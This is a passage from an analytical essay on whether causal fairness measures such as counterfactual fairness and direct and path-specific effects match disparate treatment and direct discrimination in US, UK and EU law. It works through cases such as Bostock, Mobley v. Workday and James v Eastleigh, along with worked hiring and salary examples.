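If police have scrutinized Black people more heavily, a clean record is stronger evidence of innocence for a Black suspect than for a white one. A prosecutor who took this into account would charge white suspects with clean records more often than Black suspects with clean records, and a test of the direct effect of race would find discrimination against the white suspects. A prosecutor who ignored it would pass the test. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that nobody can say which prosecutor discriminates without first deciding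 what equal treatment requires when policing has been unequal.

The effect of perceived race can still be defined in this example, so the but-for question still has an answer. If a prosecutor reads the same file differently after learning the suspect's race, her perception of race changed the decision, and an experimenter can measure that change without separating the beliefs that produced it. But the example does undermine the assumption that two suspects with identical files are alike in every way that matters to the prosecutor.

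### Finding the right counterpart

Criteria that let the applicant's record change face a different problem, which Lily Hu sets out in a two-part essay. In the first part, *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019), she criticizes the direct effect for treating race as a surface trait, which makes preferring a Greg to an equally qualified Jamal look merely irrational. Researchers compare those names, rather than Katie and Claire, because of what Greg and Jamal convey about race.

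Path-specific criteria seem to do better, because they can also count the effects of race on a person's schooling and work history. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Hu asks which white applicant they would compare with Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. She describes three candidates:

| Jamal's white counterpart | School | Grade average |
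|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Same school | 3.70 |
| Adjusted for the racial gap within the school | Same school | 3.90 |
| Adjusted for the national racial gap | Nearby, mostly white school | 3.82 |

An employer with a cutoff of 3.85 would reject Jamal and hire only one of the three Gregs, so a finding of discrimination depends on which Greg is compared with Jamal. Hu says the choice cannot be made on causal grounds, because the gaps are all equally real. In her view, people first judge that an outcome is unfair and then choose the causal paths that support this, so the causal model contributes little to the judgment.

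A causal modeller can answer part of this objection. Comparisons with the counterparts at the two schools measure different effects: one is the effect of race within a school, and the other includes the choice of school. Once the analyst has chosen the paths and drawn a correct graph, the size of the adjustment is a matter of fact. Hu is right that the graph cannot determine which paths are unfair, but supporters of path-specific criteria, such as Nabi and Shpitser, agree. Her objection is more serious in court, where two experts could each defend a different counterpart and no statute specifies which paths to count.

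Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, list what an analyst should settle before relying on such a comparison. Their example is the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." The analyst has to say:

- what kind of category "Latina" is, and who has the knowledge to define it;
- which facts about Nora stay fixed, and why it is socially reasonable to fix them;
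- what makes one imagined world more similar to ours than another;
- whether the answer would change under a different theory of counterfactuals;
- what the model loses by turning her ethnicity into a variable, and whether this could do harm.

The list is useful because two analysts can agree on all the data about Nora and still disagree about the sentence. One analyst might imagine a woman with the same grades and essay but a different surname, and the other a woman who grew up in a different neighbourhood.

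Kasirzadeh and Smart go further and suggest that counterfactual fairness may be workable only if race is a biological trait. They reject Kusner and colleagues' suggestion that experimenters could vary the perception of race, because there is no agreed account of what people perceive. The witch example answers this well. Ursula can study what people do when they think they see a witch without believing in witches herself, and researchers can likewise study responses to perceived race without treating race as biological. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything about the person the same except the attribute, a description that fits the direct effect better.

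### Parts and signals of race

Other researchers have tried to keep the causal approach by changing something more specific than race. In 2016 Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes names, dialect, neighbourhood and skin colour. An experimenter who cannot change the whole bundle can still change one stick, for example by putting a different name on a job application.

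Kohler-Hausmann objects that the components of race get their meaning from the whole, so removing or replacing one may alter the others. Mossé and colleagues give the example of an experiment that floods a city with applications from men named Jamal, which could change what employers associate with the name. They reply that experiments are usually too small for this to matter, although a sweeping policy change might be large enough.

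The bundle approach makes experiments possible, but it does not show which sticks the law protects. If an employer rejects people from distant neighbourhoods because they tend to arrive late, changing an applicant's address will change the decision. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, address may well be one of the sticks. Yet the rule looks like a case of disparate impact, unless the employer chose it as a proxy for race. If the effect of any stick counted as an effect of race, much of what is now disparate impact would become disparate treatment.

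In 2014, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggested that researchers imagine changing the social consequences of race rather than race itself. When a gap in health between Black and white people remained after adjusting for income and similar measures, they interpreted it as the gap that would remain if Black people had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood resources as white people.

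For example, suppose that 60 percent of white people and 30 percent of Black people are well off. Among the well off, 10 percent of white people and 15 percent of Black people have a certain disease, and among everyone else the rates are 20 and 25 percent. The overall rates are

White: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 percent

Black: 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 25 = 22 percent

If 60 percent of Black people were well off and nothing else changed, their rate would be 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 25 = 19 percent. Equal resources would remove three of the eight points. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that everything else would stay the same, since race might affect health differently in a society where wealth was distributed so differently.

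Even if the calculation is right, it answers a question about policy. The remaining five points could come from doctors who treat Black patients worse, from pollution or from anything else the study did not measure. A similar calculation for hiring would show how much equal qualifications would narrow the gap, but not whether an employer rejected anyone because of race.

Weinberger's 2022 proposal is closer to the legal question. He treats a name as a signal that race produces, much as a disease produces a symptom. Changing the name makes the employer respond as if the applicant's race had changed, which reveals one path by which race affects the decision. This reasoning holds only if the name is not part of race itself.

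Mossé and colleagues think this concedes too much. To avoid the constitutive objection in every case, Weinberger would have to classify education, neighbourhood and social position as signals too. Race would then be little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the idea of race his opponents reject. Mossé and colleagues also note evidence that a name can change how people interpret the rest of an application, including the applicant's university and earlier jobs.

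For a disparate treatment claim, the loss may not matter much. An employer who sees only a written application can respond to an applicant's race only through what the application reveals or suggests. If the applicant would have been interviewed under a different name, and the name mattered because of the race it suggested, the applicant has strong evidence that race made the difference. A court does not have to decide whether the name is part of race or a sign of it.

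### Race as a summary of other facts

Mossé and colleagues offer the most developed recent reply, which accepts that names and schooling may be part of race. They argue that both sides wrongly assume that every variable must appear in a single causal model. Their alternative, causal abstraction, uses two models of the same situation, one detailed and one simplified.

They explain it with a bird that has learned to peck at red objects. A detailed model includes shades such as crimson, scarlet and turquoise, and a simplified one includes only red and blue. A mapping called an alignment assigns each shade to its colour. Modularity has to hold only within each model, so the fact that nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade is no reason to deny that redness causes the pecking.

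The simplified model is acceptable if it is causally consistent with the detailed one. To check this, an analyst changes the shade in the detailed model, observes whether the bird pecks and translates the result into the simplified model. Changing the colour directly in the simplified model must give the same result. Changing crimson to turquoise and changing scarlet to turquoise should therefore both have the same effect on pecking as changing red to blue.

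For race, the detailed model contains ancestry, appearance, name, education and other social facts, and the alignment specifies how they combine into a racial category. An experiment with two résumés then measures the effect of race if

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

This shows that a causal model can include a socially constructed category without contradiction, but not that race has a single effect to estimate. Suppose that changing the name from Greg to Jamal lowers the chance of a callback by three percentage points, while changing the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by eight. Both changes make it more likely that the applicant is Black, but their effects differ, so the equation cannot hold for both. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, but they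 acknowledge that deciding how close is close enough is partly a moral question. They also leave open whether the effects of race are similar enough across settings for it to count as a single cause.

A plaintiff may not need to identify a single effect of race or sex, since it is enough to show one comparison in which the employer treated her worse because of it. She still has to defend that comparison. Mossé and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a man and a woman with similar résumés go to the same job interviews, both in skirts and makeup. One side says only sex differs between them. The other says norms about clothing are part of gender, so the man should wear what men usually wear. If an employer would hire the woman in a skirt and a man in a suit, but not a man in a skirt, comparing her with the man in a skirt shows sex discrimination, but comparing her with the man in a suit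 does not.

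## What courts mean by "because of"

A plaintiff who has found the right comparison must still show that the employer treated her worse "because of" her race or sex, and US lawyers disagree about what that phrase requires. Some hold that disparate treatment requires intention, meaning that the attribute must have been somebody's reason for acting. Others hold that it requires only causation, meaning that the decision would have been different if the attribute had been different. Causal criteria test everything the causal view requires, but only part of what the intention view requires.

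An employer who openly refuses to hire women discriminates under both views. The views differ on the sincere manager from earlier, who would have thought better of the same work from a white employee. Only the causal view clearly treats this as discrimination. They also differ on an employer who is determined to promote a man when the only woman in contention is too weak a candidate to win anyway, because the employer intends to discriminate but her sex doesn't affect the outcome.

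### The standards since 1989

*The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* (Eyer, 2021) traces the causal view to a 1978 pension case, *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*. The department made women pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the treatment would have been different but for the person's sex, and called this a "simple test".

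The test is less simple when an employer has several reasons. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm declined to make Ann Hopkins a partner. Some partners objected to her harshness with staff, and some thought she was not feminine enough. Bavli explains in *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* that six justices agreed on a rule for such cases, though not in a single majority opinion. The plaintiff had to show that sex was a motivating or substantial factor in the decision. The employer could then escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without considering sex. Four justices doubted that Congress wanted plaintiffs "to identify the precise causal role played by legitimate and illegitimate motivations".

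In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress kept the plaintiff's half of this rule but weakened the employer's defense. Under Title VII, an employer is now liable if a protected attribute was a motivating factor, even if the employer had other motives. If the employer proves it would have made the same decision without considering the attribute, that only limits the remedy. A court can still declare the practice unlawful, order the employer to stop and award legal fees, but it cannot award damages or the job.

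The Supreme Court has since refused to read the looser standard into other laws. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), a 54-year-old employee said his company had demoted him because of his age. The Court held that "because of" in the age discrimination statute means but-for causation, and that the burden of proof stays with the employee throughout. *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) applied the same standard to claims that an employer punished a worker for complaining about discrimination. *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) applied it to Section 1981, a law from 1866 that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. The Court said that the statute directs attention to a counterfactual: "what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white?"

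*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) applied the but-for test broadly. The employers had fired people for being gay or transgender. The Court reasoned that an employer who fires a woman for marrying a woman would not have fired a man for marrying a woman, which makes her sex a but-for cause. It also stressed that a decision can have more than one but-for cause. Eyer thinks some civil rights advocates overlooked this when they warned that plaintiffs would have to prove discrimination was the only cause. She cites a 1976 case in which Black and white employees had committed a serious offence, but the employer fired only the white ones. The offence and their race were both but-for causes, because the fired employees would have kept their jobs if they had not committed the offence or if they had been Black.

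| Law | Claim | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | But-for cause or motivating factor, with limited remedies if the employer proves it would have decided the same way |
| Title VII | Retaliation | But-for cause |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Private employees | But-for cause |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Federal employees | Motivating factor, but a but-for cause for individual relief |
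| Section 1981 | Race discrimination in contracts, including employment | But-for cause |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Disability discrimination | Courts differ; some require a but-for cause |

Suppose a manager rejects a 60-year-old woman partly for her age and partly for her sex, but would have rejected her anyway because of a bad reference. The employer is liable under Title VII but not under the age statute.

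### Intent and pretext

None of these decisions abandoned the idea that disparate treatment is intentional. The leading constitutional authority for that idea is *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which concerned a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C. Black applicants failed the test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that unequal results do not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection unless the government had a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans, nearly all of them men, for civil service jobs. It explained that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy "because of" its effects on a group, not merely "in spite of" them.

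In employment cases, the *McDonnell Douglas* steps let a plaintiff prove intent without an admission from the employer. If she shows that the employer's stated reason is false, a jury may, but need not, infer that the real reason was discriminatory. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the final question is whether discrimination took place, not whether the employer lied. In causal terms, proof of pretext eliminates one rival explanation. If lateness was not why a company fired a woman, both her sex and a personal grudge become more likely causes.

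Conversely, a true reason does not rule out discrimination. Eyer describes a 2013 Pennsylvania case in which a manager repeatedly used racially derogatory language about an employee, including while firing him. The judge ruled for the company without a trial because the employee had not shown that its stated reason was false. Under a but-for test, the employee could win even if that reason was true, provided the manager would have forgiven a white employee for the same thing.

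The Ohio Department of Youth Services passed over Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, for a promotion that went to a lesbian colleague. It then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. Because Ames belonged to a majority group, the appeals court required her to produce extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement because Title VII protects every individual on the same terms. The ruling did not change the *McDonnell Douglas* steps or the need for intent, but it brought the law closer to the formula for counterfactual fairness, which treats a change from one group to the other the same way in both directions.

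### The case that causation is the core

Eyer argues that the intent requirement rests on a historical mistake. In the 1960s and 1970s, judges and scholars assumed that people who discriminate know they are doing it. On that assumption, "disparate treatment" and "intentional discrimination" describe the same cases, so the Supreme Court used the two phrases interchangeably. Research on bias has since shown that people often treat others differently without realizing it. One of Eyer's examples is a supervisor who notices a Black worker's mistakes far more often than a white worker's.

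She also points out that the Court accepted evidence that cannot reveal intent. A large shortfall in Black hires, as in *Hazelwood*, can suggest that race affected decisions, but it cannot show whether the decision-makers knew that it did. If conscious intent were the core of the doctrine, such figures would be an odd way to prove a violation.

Judges have developed technical rules that, in Eyer's view, distract them from asking whether discrimination happened. For example, some judges discount biased comments as "stray remarks". In one case, a jury found for a woman whose supervisor was overheard saying that the employer fired her because "she's been pregnant three times in three years". The courts set the verdict aside, treating the comment as a stray remark. By a count Eyer cites, dismissals before trial make up 86 percent of litigated outcomes in discrimination cases. She would replace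 these rules with one factual question, whether the outcome would have been different.

*Bostock* is Eyer's best evidence and also a difficulty for her. The employers said they had meant to discriminate by sexual orientation or gender identity, not by sex, and they lost. Yet the Court acknowledged that its earlier decisions require the difference in treatment to be intentional. On Eyer's narrow reading of this requirement, the employer must have meant to fire the employee, and must have done so because of a trait that turns out to depend on sex, but need not have thought of it as sex discrimination.

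A pure but-for test would also need some limit. Eyer discusses an example from two other legal scholars, in which a woman named Libby stops at a Libertarian Party meeting on her way to dinner and arrives just after the restaurant has given away its last table. She would have had a table but for her party membership, but the restaurant did not discriminate against Libertarians. Eyer answers that membership must affect how the defendant responds to a person, not just how she came to be in her situation. This limit concerns how the cause leads to the outcome, so it does not reintroduce an intent requirement.

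Eyer's argument is persuasive as a reading of the statute's words but less so as a description of what judges do. She reports that federal courts' model jury instructions differ: under some, jurors decide whether there was differential treatment, and under others, whether there was intentional discrimination. Her extension of the test to government policies is more speculative. She would ask whether Massachusetts would have adopted a job preference that shut out nearly all men, and thinks the answer is obviously no. She may be right, but no experiment or audit could check that answer the way an auditor can check a hiring program by rerunning it.

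### When two reasons are each enough

Bavli objects to the but-for test for a different reason. He imagines an employer who promotes a man over a woman named Lisa. The employer believes men are more capable and wanted to promote a man, but Lisa was also far less qualified than the man who was promoted. She would have lost the promotion even if the employer had not been prejudiced, so under the but-for test her sex did not cause the decision.

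But the same reasoning also rules out her weak qualifications as a cause, because the prejudiced employer would still have chosen the man if she had been well qualified. Either reason alone was enough for the employer to reject her, so under the but-for test, neither was a cause. Lawyers know this problem from accident cases, such as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone.

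Bavli thinks the motivating-factor test is a poor fix. It requires only that prejudice somehow motivated the decision, not that it made a difference, and it leaves juries to rely on intuition. He prefers the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. Lisa's sex counts as a cause because the employer's prejudice against women was enough to produce the decision against her, regardless of her qualifications.

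Some invented numbers show where the three tests differ. Suppose a manager gives each candidate penalty points and rejects anyone with 10 or more. One woman gets points for being a woman and for a weak record:

| Points for sex | Points for record | But-for cause? | Motivating factor? | NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 12 | No | Yes | No |

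If the manager counted 4 points against her for her sex and 7 for her record, she would have got the job without the penalty for sex, so all three tests for causation are met. If the penalties were 10 and 12 points, she is in Lisa's position. If they were 4 and 12, the manager held her sex against her, but the penalty for her record was enough to exclude her and the penalty for her sex was not, so only the motivating-factor test is met.

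The NESS test has its own weakness, because its result can depend on how one divides up the reasons. Suppose the 12 points for her record consist of 6 for a missing certificate and 6 for short experience. The missing certificate and her sex then add up to 10 points, which is enough to reject her, but the missing certificate alone is not enough. Her sex becomes a NESS cause although nothing about the decision has changed, so the outcome of a case could depend on whether a lawyer describes her weak record as one reason or two.

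Eyer replies to supporters of the looser standard that it has achieved little, because plaintiffs seldom use it and fail about as often when they do. She adds that the but-for test already covers most mixed-motive decisions. It covers the case of the woman with 4 and 7 points, but it does not help Lisa. Under Title VII's motivating-factor rule, Lisa could win a declaration and her legal fees, but a 60-year-old man in the same position would get nothing under the age statute. Bavli would hold the employer liable in both cases and use the rules on damages to prevent windfalls.

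Counterfactual fairness misses the same discrimination as the but-for test if an auditor applies it to final decisions. The hiring program from earlier gives men 4 extra points and hires anyone who scores at least 40. With each woman's CV held fixed, the lack of a bonus is a but-for cause of rejection only for women who score at least 36 but less than 40. If the auditor compares scores instead, every woman has a 4-point difference. Comparing decisions corresponds to the but-for test, and comparing scores comes closer to the motivating-factor test, with the advantage that an auditor can measure a program's penalties, while a jury has to guess how a manager weighed an applicant's sex.

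### Intent and algorithms

Someone who writes a 4-point bonus for men into a formula has plainly used sex as a factor on purpose. Intent is harder to establish for most modern systems, which learn their weights from data. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI. A system has no intent of its own, so a plaintiff would have to prove what its developer or user intended, and complex systems are too opaque to support such an inference.

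Banks and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model never receives an applicant's race but picks up proxies for it from where people shop, bank and live. The lender may reject many more Black applicants even though nobody intended to. They doubt that courts would count this as a racial classification either, given how formally the Supreme Court defines the term.

They conclude that disparate impact is the main doctrine that can reach such cases, and they urge lawmakers to strengthen it. That may be difficult, because in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that disparate impact liability should cover only practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, which would bring back the problem of intent.

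Banks and colleagues do not consider Eyer's alternative, which is to keep disparate treatment but stop looking for a state of mind. The system's opacity would then matter less, since an auditor can change an input and observe the result without knowing what anyone intended. But this would not settle the lender's case. The model's prediction would stay the same if the auditor changed only the applicant's race in the record, but it might change if the auditor also changed everything that race had influenced.

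### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US lawsuit over hiring algorithms has tested the intent requirement. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

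The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Judge Rita Lin accepted that Mobley had plausibly alleged he was qualified. She also accepted that the software could have inferred his race and age from his 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. But he had alleged only that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, and under the appeals court's precedents, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. She allowed him to seek to restore the claims if evidence of intent emerged.

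The disparate impact claims survived, and in discussing them the judge found it plausible that the software rejected Mobley "based on a factor other than his qualifications, such as a protected trait". A court can therefore accept, at least at this early stage, that race or age may have caused the rejections and still find no claim for disparate treatment. This is a problem for the view that disparate treatment is the same thing as causation.

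The judge asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. He conceded that an employer who did not know about the design could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. She held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent when the employer hands over the job of rejecting applicants to the vendor's software.

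Mobley went ahead on disparate impact alone, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Other plaintiffs have since joined him and added claims under California law and claims of sex discrimination, most of which survived another motion to dismiss in June 2026. The judge has also ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims about age, HR Dive reported.

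The next dispute is over whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November, in which Workday opposed a class action and asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Part of Workday's argument is counterfactual. It says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join such a lawsuit will mostly report rejections whichever employers they applied to. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

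### Direct discrimination in the UK and the EU

The nearest equivalent of disparate treatment in British and European law is "direct discrimination", which does not require a discriminatory motive. The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people of pensionable age swim free at its pool, and at the time women reached that age at 60 and men at 65. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he paid 75 pence. The council only wanted to help people with low incomes. The House of Lords, then the highest court, nevertheless ruled for Mr James by three votes to two, because he would have got in free but for his sex.

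The Court of Justice of the European Communities reached a similar result the same year in *Dekker*. A Dutch training centre wanted to hire a woman but turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her leave. The court held that this was direct discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. It did not matter that the centre's motive was financial, or that no man had applied.

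Britain's Equality Act 2010 also includes the counterfactual in its text, comparing how an employer treats a person with how it treats "or would treat" others. EU directives use similar words. Causal criteria therefore fit direct discrimination under British and EU law better than they fit US disparate treatment, where a plaintiff who proves causation may still lose for failing to prove intent.

Courts do not always require but-for causation. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that it is enough if race significantly influenced the outcome, even if the decision-maker was unaware of that influence. Lisa would have a good claim under that rule, but a test that compares only final decisions would miss it.

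Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth apply these principles to software in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). They argue that some biased algorithms are directly discriminatory, for example when a system relies on a feature that corresponds exactly to a protected group, as pensionable age did for people aged 61. Most lawyers had assumed that biased algorithms raise only questions of indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact. The distinction matters because an employer can defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but usually has no such defence for direct discrimination.

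Causal criteria classify some cases differently from the courts. Suppose an employer hires only people above a certain height. Many rejected women would have been tall enough if they had been men, so the rule violates counterfactual fairness, as the swimming charge does. British law would treat the height rule as indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify, because some women are tall and some men are short. A test that holds height and pension status fixed makes the opposite mistake and finds no discrimination in either case. Software can also rely on a close but inexact match. In the earlier example, 101 weak clues together identified an applicant's sex about 98 percent of the time, and neither *James* nor *Dekker* settles whether that is close enough to an exact match.

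## Which causal effect counts as disparate treatment

Causal tests give different results for the employer who hires only tall people. Counterfactual fairness measures the total effect of sex, while a test that holds height fixed measures only the direct effect. An auditor who reports that sex affected a decision therefore has to say which effect it was, and a court has to know which one the law prohibits.

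Researchers have proposed three answers. Plečko and Bareinboim tie disparate treatment to the direct effect, and disparate impact to the indirect effect and to associations that arise from common causes. Makhlouf and colleagues also count using the protected attribute through a proxy as disparate treatment. Counterfactual fairness, which Xiang matches to the but-for test, forbids any total effect of the attribute.

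In a later version of their paper, Plečko and Bareinboim place the two doctrines at opposite ends of a spectrum. At one end, a decision-maker must avoid only direct effects, which Plečko and Bareinboim see as the minimum requirement. At the other, the attribute must not affect the outcome at all. Business necessity determines where a case falls between them.

### Equal pay that hides a penalty

The total effect can miss plain discrimination, as Plečko and Bareinboim show with a startup that sets salaries. Let A be 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, W an employee's performance and Y the salary, in arbitrary units:

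W = −A + U_W

Y = A + W + U_Y

U_W and U_Y are background factors that average zero and do not depend on sex. Women perform better than men by 1 unit on average. The executive who sets salaries has an unconscious bias that adds 1 to every man's pay. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = A + (−A + U_W) + U_Y = U_W + U_Y

A cancels out, so the total effect of sex is zero for every employee and the salaries are counterfactually fair. For example, a woman with U_W = 2 and U_Y = 0 has a performance of 2 and earns 2. As a man, she would have had a performance of 1 and a bonus of 1, and would still have earned 2. But if her performance had stayed at 2 and the executive had treated her as a man, she would have earned 3. The direct effect is 1, and every woman earns 1 less than an otherwise similar man who does equally good work.

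She has a strong claim under the question in *Carson*, which keeps everything else the same. The but-for question alone does not settle her claim, because the answer depends on whether the imagined man performs as well as she does. In *Comcast*, the Supreme Court asked what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white, but did not say what else about the plaintiff would have changed. The total effect cannot be the only test of disparate treatment, because this startup could then pay men more for the same work and still comply with the law.

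The example also shows that a decision can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still fail the test for direct effects, so counterfactual fairness is not simply a stricter version of that test. A test at the strict end of the spectrum therefore has to rule out the effect along each path separately, not just the net effect.

An auditor can miss discrimination even in the direct effect by averaging it over too many people. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company favours young men over young women by 20 percentage points, and older women over older men by the same amount. The average direct effect is zero across all applicants, 3.6 points among women and 20 points among young applicants.

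An employer could also choose to measure the direct effect only in a group where it is zero. In another example, a company gives a 10-point advantage to men with less than 20 years of education. It argues that it mainly cares about highly educated applicants, among whom the direct effect is zero. But Title VII protects "any individual", so this defense fails against a claim by a woman with 16 years of education.

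### A gap that comes from applicants' choices

The reverse case is the Berkeley model in which admission depends only on the department. There, 20 percent of the women applied elsewhere but would have applied to science if they had been men. The admission rate in science is 70 points higher than elsewhere, so if each applicant makes the same impression either way, 70 percent of those women were rejected by the department they chose but would have got into science. They make up 14 percent of all the women (0.2 × 0.7).

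Under counterfactual fairness, every one of these women is a victim of the admissions process. Yet the university treated each of them exactly as it treated men who applied to the same department. In a footnote, Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that society may be "guilty" of giving women the wrong incentives, although the university may not have discriminated. This distinction fits disparate treatment well. If the women have a complaint about the university, it belongs under disparate impact, where the university could try to justify its admission rates.

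The answer would change if the university had steered women away from science. Similarly, suppose a sales firm gives its best clients to men and then promotes whoever sells the most. Sex has no direct effect on promotion when sales are held fixed, but the firm has still treated women worse, which an auditor could detect by measuring the direct effect of sex on client assignment. An auditor who uses the direct effect should therefore apply it to the employer's earlier decisions as well as the last one.

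### Programs that never receive the attribute

For a program that never receives the protected attribute, the direct effect is zero by construction. If the program computes Ŷ = g(W) from other inputs W, then changing A while holding W fixed gives

g(W) − g(W) = 0

This also follows from Plečko and Bareinboim's definition of direct discrimination, which requires A to be an input to the decision. If disparate treatment means only a direct effect, the causal test of a program that doesn't receive A must agree with a check of the program's list of inputs, and the check takes much less work. The causal test is still useful for human decisions, because nobody can get a complete list of what a manager considered. It is also useful for programs that receive A, because it measures how much difference A makes.

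Proxies are a problem for this narrow reading. Take the hiring program S = 5E + 3H + 4A, and suppose the developer replaces sex with T, the title on the application form (1 for "Mr" and 0 for "Ms"):

S = 5E + 3H + 4T

If every applicant uses the expected title, the scores don't change. But sex now affects the score through T, a mediator, so the direct effect is zero. A rule that a developer could evade this easily would offer little protection. The auditor can treat T as another record of sex, but would then have to decide how closely an input must match sex to count as a record of it.

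Makhlouf and colleagues' wider view covers this case. Its weakness is that it also covers experience, which is correlated with sex but which an employer may have a good reason to use. US law partly relies on purpose to separate such cases, as in *Feeney*. Whether a program's use of hobbies is disparate treatment may therefore depend on why the developer included them, and measuring the effects of sex on the score would not reveal that reason.

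The choice of inputs is itself a decision. A causal graph of the applicants holds the program's formula fixed, so it cannot show whether the developer chose hobbies because they favour men. That requires asking a different counterfactual question, whether the developer would have kept hobbies in the formula if they had favoured women. Emails or records of rejected versions of the formula might help answer it.

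Biased training labels raise a further difficulty. Suppose the startup trains a program to predict its old salaries from performance alone, using linear regression. If half of the employees are men and both background factors have a variance of 1, the program pays the following amount for each unit of performance:

1 + Cov(A, W) / Var(W) = 1 − 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.8

The executive paid 1 for each unit. The program pays less because the best performers in its data are mostly women, whom the executive underpaid. Women now earn 0.8 more than men on average, whereas their performance would have earned them 1 more without the bias. A fifth of the old penalty has therefore survived in a program with no direct effect. (If women and men performed equally well on average, none of it would survive.)

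Counterfactual fairness does reject the new program, but for the wrong reason. It treats the women's lead of 0.8 as unfair to men, although the women's work justifies a larger one. Neither test identifies the remaining fifth as left over from the executive's bias. A plaintiff would need evidence about the old salaries as well as the program to show that.

Removing the attribute does not guarantee counterfactual fairness in real data either. Mahajan, in *CausalFairnessInAction*, trained models on the law school data to predict students' average grades. Without race as an input, the predictions for Black students rose by 0.50 when their race was changed to white. With race as an input, the shift was almost zero. This comparison needs caution, because the near-zero shift is hard to reconcile with another result. The model that used race predicted grades 0.98 higher for white students than for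 Black students, and since Mahajan's graph has no confounders, the individual shifts should average roughly that gap.

### Two comparators

In discrimination law, a comparator is the person with whom a plaintiff compares herself. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, distinguish two kinds. A *ceteris paribus* comparator ("all else being equal") differs from the plaintiff only in the protected attribute. A *mutatis mutandis* comparator ("with the appropriate adjustments") differs in the protected attribute and also has the other features the plaintiff would have had without the attribute's effects. The first corresponds to the direct effect of the attribute and the second to its total effect.

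Their example is Clara, a researcher whose university denied her tenure because she had published only 12 papers. Mike also published 12 papers and did not get tenure, while Vincent published 18 and did. Clara is a mother, and researchers have found that parenthood reduces women's academic output more than men's. She has no case if she is compared with Mike, and she has one compared with Vincent only if motherhood reduced her output by six papers. If it reduced her output by three, her comparator would be a man with 15 papers, and they do not say whether 15 would have been enough.

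Alvarez and Ruggieri see the second comparator as a way to pursue "substantive equality" through law, which means changing unequal conditions instead of taking them as given. They also offer it as an answer to Kohler-Hausmann, who objected that the usual comparison leaves out how race shapes the rest of a person's life. They do not argue that either comparator is always better.

Mike is the better comparator for disparate treatment because he is the one "similarly situated" to Clara. Comparing her with Vincent would make the university responsible for how her household divided its childcare. Her stronger argument is that counting papers without allowing for parenthood burdens women more than men, which is a claim of disparate impact.

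Finding a *ceteris paribus* comparator in real data takes some judgment. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept anyone with a different value of the attribute whose other features are close enough to the plaintiff's:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here x and x′ are the two people's other features, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest difference the analyst will tolerate. The result depends on which features d includes.

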